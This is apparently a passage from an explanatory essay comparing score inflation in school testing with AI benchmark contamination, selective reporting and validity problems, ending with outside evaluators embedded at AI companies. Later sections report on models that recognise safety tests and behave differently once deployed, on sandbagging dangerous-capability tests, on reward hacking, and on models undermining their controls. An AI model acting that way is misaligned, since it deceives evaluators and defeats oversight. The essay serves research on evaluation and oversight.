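| GSM8K, closely matched new problems | Phi-2 | Over 56 | Over 50 | −6 |
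| GSM8K, closely matched new problems | Strongest models in 2024 | – | – | About 0 |
| MMLU, same questions reworded | Average of six models | – | – | −7.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, compared with harder DeepSWE tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 0 | −39 |
| DeepSWE, same tasks altered | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 68.0 | −15.8 |
| DeepSWE, same tasks altered | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8 | 62.5 | −13.3 |
| Unpublished physics problems, with web access | GPT-6 Astra | No public version | 98 | – |

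## What carries over from schools to AI developers, and what does not

When AI models were retested on new questions, some scores held up and others fell, as in schools. The school research can help with AI to the extent that a company training a model resembles a school preparing a class.

| Case | Who prepares; who takes the test | Who sets, gives and reports it | What is at stake | How predictable it is | Audit |
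|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US district, 1986–90 | Teachers; third-graders | A publisher sets it, the district reports school results | Schools' reputations | Very: the same commercial test for years | The old test and a newly written one |
| Kentucky | Teachers; pupils | The state sets and reports it | Bonuses and sanctions for schools | Fairly: written answers, but familiar kinds of question | NAEP |
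| Texas | Teachers; pupils | The state sets and reports it, teachers give it to their own classes | Graduation, school ratings, staff evaluations | Very: new questions resemble old ones | NAEP |
| Chicago | Teachers; pupils | A publisher sets it, the district acts on the results | Moving up a grade, school probation | Very: one version came back twice | A state test that had stakes of its own |
| New York, grades 3–8 | Teachers; pupils | The state sets, marks and reports it | Sanctions for schools | Very: near-copies from year to year | NAEP and trial check questions |
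| Kenya | Teachers; pupils | The government sets it | Prizes for teachers | Very: a well-known multiple-choice format | A charity's own exams |
| Andhra Pradesh | Teachers; pupils | A specialist firm sets it, outside teams give it | Bonuses for teachers | Less: many unfamiliar questions | No separate test |
| England | Teachers; 16-year-olds | Exam boards set and mark it, the government publishes school results | Pupils' next steps, league tables | Fairly: the papers keep their structure | National Reference Test |
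| AI benchmarks | Developers; their own models | Researchers or companies set it, developers often run and report it | Customers and investors | Completely, if the questions are public | Occasional retests by outsiders |

The stakes for developers are large. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Benchmarks also have a growing role in law. The European Union's AI Act refers to them in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

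### What carries over

A benchmark score, like a school test score, overstates progress when the topics that improve most count for more on the test than in the domain it is meant to measure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If the score is a simple average over all questions, a ten-point improvement in law raises it nearly six times as much as a ten-point improvement in chemistry. A developer could raise the score by training on more legal text, although few people would say that law makes up six times as much of general knowledge as chemistry.

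Predictable questions cause similar trouble in AI benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that reuse the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The AIME's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, as the writers of the Massachusetts test did with 3:4:5 triangles, so a high score would not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

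Inflation can also distort comparisons between test-takers. In the 20 Texas schools, uneven preparation may explain why a school's rank on the state test was almost unrelated to its rank on other tests. In AI, image classifiers kept their ranking on new pictures, but some language models' scores fell much more than others' on new arithmetic problems.

Training data is a likely reason for the difference. Sühr and colleagues cite research showing that rankings stay stable only if all the models were trained on the same data. Researchers comparing image classifiers generally used one shared training set. Companies that build language models each collect their own data, so a benchmark may appear many times in one model's training data and not at all in a rival's. Buyers who care only about which model ranks first therefore have as much reason to want a retest as those who care about the exact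 score.

### Memorised questions and faster preparation

For pupils to memorise leaked answers, as those in Texarkana did, somebody has to leak them and the pupils have to study them. A language model can absorb a whole benchmark without anyone intending it. The files of BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark, include a unique string of characters to warn developers not to train on the text. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had memorised the string and that OpenAI left BIG-Bench out of its published results. The memorised string shows that files containing it were in the training data, but not how many answers the model had learned or how much they would have raised its score.

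The 1990 retest used a parallel form of the test with different questions, which made leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the high scores. For a public benchmark, leaked answers are the first explanation to check, so evaluators need new questions even when nobody suspects the developer of cheating.

Training may also adapt to a test faster than teaching does. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that models adapt to tests directly, because benchmarks feed straight into the reward that a model learns to increase, and that a model can therefore find a shortcut no person has noticed. A teacher has to notice a pattern in past papers, plan a lesson around it and get children to learn it, and people often ignore even obvious shortcuts. In England, this process took about three years after an exam reform.

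The essay overstates how automatic this is. A model does not learn from a test unless its developer feeds the results, or similar tasks, back into training. People at the company still choose what to train on, and commercial pressure affects that choice. But once they choose tasks that resemble the benchmark, training can teach the model to exploit features too subtle for a test designer to anticipate. Koretz and Béguin suggested searching commercial preparation guides for the patterns that teachers know about, but no such guide exists for the patterns a model has learned.

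Issues in Science and Technology therefore recommends sunset clauses, under which a benchmark becomes invalid after a set time unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. The essay lists several warning signs:

- scores suddenly reach the maximum
- the leading models bunch together
- scores rise without better results in practice
- test questions turn up in training data

The first two signs are ambiguous because they would also appear if models had mastered the tasks, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have done with the unpublished physics problems.

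### Developers who test their own models

Teachers in New York marked their own school's Regents exams and raised many marks over the pass line. AI developers often have even more control over their models' scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists what AI benchmarks lack compared with an important human exam: supervision, a check that the model tested is the one on sale, and an appeals process. A developer can run the test as often as it likes and publish only its best results.

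An AI developer can test several versions of a model and report only the best score, which a school cannot do with a pupil. This can inflate the score even if no version was trained on the questions. Suppose a company trains ten versions, and each has a 70 per cent chance of answering any question in the domain correctly. On a 500-question benchmark, chance will typically move each version's score about two percentage points up or down. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 73 per cent on average. The company can truthfully report that score, but the chosen version will average 70 per cent on new questions.

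Statistical tests would help readers judge small leads, but Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

AI scores are easier to check than school scores in one respect. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it, while a parent could not have a Regents paper marked by somebody else. Rerunning the benchmark would expose a false report but not memorised answers, because the same questions would produce the same inflated score.

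### A budget that can grow

When teachers spend time on test practice, they have less time for other teaching. An AI company can pay for more computing and add test-like material to a model's training without removing anything. The economists' model of split effort suggested that rewards do the most harm when tasks compete for a worker's time, so narrow preparation might do less harm in AI than in schools.

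Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted that model to benchmarks. A designer decides how much each task counts towards the score, and a developer then decides where to spend money. With a single task, the best weight is:

weight = *x* × *w* / (*x* + *r* × *s*)

Here *w* is the value of the task to society, *x* is how much improvement the developer gets for its money, *s* is how much the score varies by chance, and *r* is how much the developer dislikes risk. If *w* and *r* × *s* both equal 1, a task that is easy to improve (*x* = 4) should have a weight of 0.8, and a task with *x* = 1 should have a weight of 0.5. For several tasks, the model also includes the effect of training that improves more than one of them at once.

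Most benchmarks give every question the same weight. Haupt and colleagues estimated the most efficient way to improve a small open model on several common benchmarks. Training on examples with answers was most efficient for about half of the questions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good responses, was most efficient for about a third. A longer period of general training was most efficient for only 14 per cent. They conclude that simple averages push developers to favour abilities that improve with training on examples over those that need more general training. The leading models are far larger than the one they studied, so the proportions may be different for those models.

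Money and engineers' time are also limited in any given year, so a developer still has to choose how to spend them. A growing budget makes it less likely that benchmark training leaves a model worse at other things, but it does not prevent inflation. As the five-topic example showed, the score can rise faster than ability across the domain even if no ability gets worse.

### Cheap retests, and models that recognise a test

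Researchers can give a model thousands of extra questions, whereas extra testing takes pupils out of lessons and may bore them. They can also run experiments that would be impossible in a school. Sühr and colleagues mention changing the order of the answer options for the same model, and giving all models extra training on the test task before comparing them. This extra training is like giving every pupil the same coaching, so that differences in coaching no longer affect the ranking.

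Old models are especially useful because they can provide a baseline. New York's check questions lacked a reliable one, and nobody could go back and test the pupils of earlier years. A model from before a benchmark existed can still answer both the public questions and new ones, if somebody has kept a copy. Suppose it scores 60 per cent on the public questions and 55 on the new ones, and a later model scores 90 and 78. Subtracting the gain on the new questions from the gain on the public ones, as with check questions, gives an estimated inflation of 30 − 23, or 7 points. This estimate is less reliable when either score is close to zero or 100, because the score then has little room to move.

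However, some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Pupils always know when they are sitting an exam, but this does little to distort a mathematics score because knowing they are being tested does not improve their algebra. It matters more for tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

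Issues in Science and Technology compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model may learn to respond to test conditions without anyone planning it.

Eriksson and colleagues describe research showing that developers can also program models to underperform on chosen tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A company might want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities if a high one would bring extra regulation. This is a more serious problem than pupils making little effort on an audit test, because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is, while the pupils' low effort only makes score inflation look larger.

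### Benchmarks without a defined domain

The school studies could at least start from a subject and a grade. Third-grade mathematics has a curriculum and textbooks, even if people disagree about how much each topic matters. Many benchmarks are meant to measure something much vaguer, such as reasoning or harmlessness.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They began with more than 46,000 papers, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model, and had 29 specialists read the rest. The main results were:

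| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Offered evidence that it measured what it claimed to | 53.4% |

The review depended on judgement, and two specialists reading the same paper agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had published without peer review. But the shortage of random sampling is hard to dismiss. Without a list of the tasks that "reasoning" includes, nobody can say whether the questions are a fair sample of them, or write a second test that is certain to cover the same tasks.

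Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the consequences in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They adapted a method that Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, published with a colleague in 1959. It checks whether two tests of the same thing rank the models similarly and whether tests of different things agree less.

The ability benchmarks failed the second condition. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with those on another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks tended to fail the first condition, because two tests of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a common test of social bias, agreed more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

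Given these results, when scores rise on one bias benchmark but not on another, the first may be inflated, or the two may never have measured the same thing. Ho raised this doubt about state tests and NAEP, but those tests at least shared a subject. A second test is most convincing for a narrow benchmark such as GSM8K, because other people can write similar school word problems. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K broadly valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but say that claims about "logical reasoning" in general need more support.

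### Whether human test theory fits AI at all

Sühr and colleagues make the more basic objection that a test designed for people may not be valid for a language model. They compare it to a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the arm has no pulse. Test designers choose and score their questions using the answers of a particular group of people, and the results may mean nothing for anyone or anything outside that group.

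They express the point with a standard equation for the answer to one question:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

*X* is the score on the question, *ξ* is the underlying trait, *λ* is how strongly the question reflects that trait, *α* is a constant and *ε* is chance. A test compares two groups fairly only if the trait relates to the score in the same way in both. If *λ* is large for people and close to zero for models, a person and a model with equal scores do not have equal amounts of the trait.

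People who pass the bar exam tend to have many abilities that it does not test. For example, they can usually be trusted to know that the cases in a legal filing must exist. Nobody can assume the same of a model that passes. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming punished for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

Most of the argument about score inflation does not depend on a human trait. Koretz compared a test to a poll, which estimates how people will vote without explaining why. Similarly, if researchers draw questions fairly from a list of tasks, the score estimates how much of the list a model can do, however the model works internally. If a model scores 95 per cent on public questions but 80 per cent on equally hard new ones, researchers can conclude that the first score is inflated without deciding whether the model is intelligent.

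Statistical methods from human testing can also be recalibrated on models' answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) used one such method on bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction about which animals fear which. The questions fell into three groups according to which models got them right. The answer was "sheep" for every question in one group, "wolf" for almost every question in another, and "mouse" or "cat" for most questions in the third. The models' scores therefore partly reflected which animal they tended to name, a flaw in the test that the average score had hidden.

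Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, take a similar view. They want to measure stable patterns in what models do without assuming that a model has a mind like a person's, and list coaching and teaching to the test among the known dangers. Even Sühr and colleagues suggest the American professional standards for educational testing as a possible blueprint for AI. Their objection is strong against claims about a model's intelligence or personality, and against the assumption that a model with a lawyer's score has a lawyer's other skills, but weak against checking a score with new questions.

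But the reply works only where there is a list of tasks to sample from, and the review of 445 benchmarks suggests that there often isn't one.

### Secret questions or published ones

Wohnig and colleagues propose to run AI tests like supervised exams. Questions would stay secret until the test, models would answer them in a sealed computing environment, and each round would replace some of the questions. They built a prototype called PeerBench, which works as follows:

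1. A contributor writes a test and a program to mark it, and registers a digital fingerprint of both, so that any later change would show.
2. The system puts the questions to every registered model once.
3. At least three reviewers rate the test's quality, and better tests count for more in a model's total score.
4. The system retires old tests and publishes their questions, answers and reviews. Retired tests never count again.

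The prototype's questions are not as secret as intended, because it sends them to models through connections that the developers provide. A developer could keep the questions and train its next model on them. England's reference test avoids the equivalent problem because outside staff run each session. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and say that a new model's score becomes fair only once the system has retired every test in use before the model arrived.

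A stricter version would test all models at the same moment on questions that nobody uses again. This resembles Barlevy and Neal's proposal for rewarding teachers and has the same drawback. Models from different rounds would answer different questions, so their scores would be hard to compare. Companies would also have to wait for the next round to test a new model.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues instead that everyone who publishes a benchmark score should also release each question, the model's answer and the mark. To show that this is practical, it introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

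School research shows the value of such data. Jacob needed the answers to individual questions to see which skills had improved in Chicago, and could not do the same for the Illinois test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also checked whether models that did well on the rest of MMLU were more likely to get each question right. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for some others, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Outsiders could not have looked for such faults if the questions had been secret.

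The two proposals conflict because a published question soon becomes training data. PeerBench publishes its tests once they are retired, and the case for question-level data allows for embargoes, access for approved researchers and some questions that stay hidden. Delaying publication is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves two problems. First, measuring progress over several years requires some repeated questions, as in England's reference test, and these must stay secret while in use. Second, published questions serve as past papers, as they did in New York, so keeping the next set secret will not prevent inflation unless its writers also vary what they ask and how they ask it.

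### Check questions and a monitoring test

Built-in check questions should work better in AI benchmarks than they did in New York schools, where each pupil answered only a handful. A model can answer a thousand, which reduces the margin of error to about three percentage points. A benchmark could mix familiar questions with altered ones and report the two scores separately, using older models' scores to adjust for any difference in difficulty. The questions would still need replacing once developers had seen them, and someone would have to work out which alterations to make.

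A separate monitoring test, like England's reference test, is harder to copy. It works partly because no single school can gain much by preparing for it. If an AI version tested the five leading companies and published only their average, a company that raised its own score by 20 points would raise the average by 4. Publishing each company's score, as customers would want, would make the test another high-stakes benchmark, even if its questions stayed secret.

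Results from actual use offer another check. Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils into college and work, and AI systems also leave records of their work. But a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found that monitoring of AI systems after release was still underdeveloped compared with testing before release.

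Wohnig and colleagues suggest that the same institute, or another neutral body, could run supervised AI exams and pay for them with modest fees and public money. They present these exams as an addition to open benchmarks. Developers would practise on old questions and earn a certified score on new ones.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside marking ended the manipulation of New York's Regents exams, and outside supervision exposed the inflated scores in Madhya Pradesh. The two companies with the best-known AI models have recently given outsiders access, mainly to assess safety rather than to recheck the scores the companies advertise.

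In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish its results.

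Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information, and did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Koretz, Linn and colleagues faced a similar limit when they could not name their district or its tests.

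OpenAI had already let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, during training as well as in finished models. Apollo Research may also explain publicly what it was unable to do.

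OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge.

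Of the work announced so far, Transluce's comes closest to an audit of test scores. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) to see how well those tests capture what models actually do. The review is short, and OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily, whereas American states could not skip NAEP without losing federal money.
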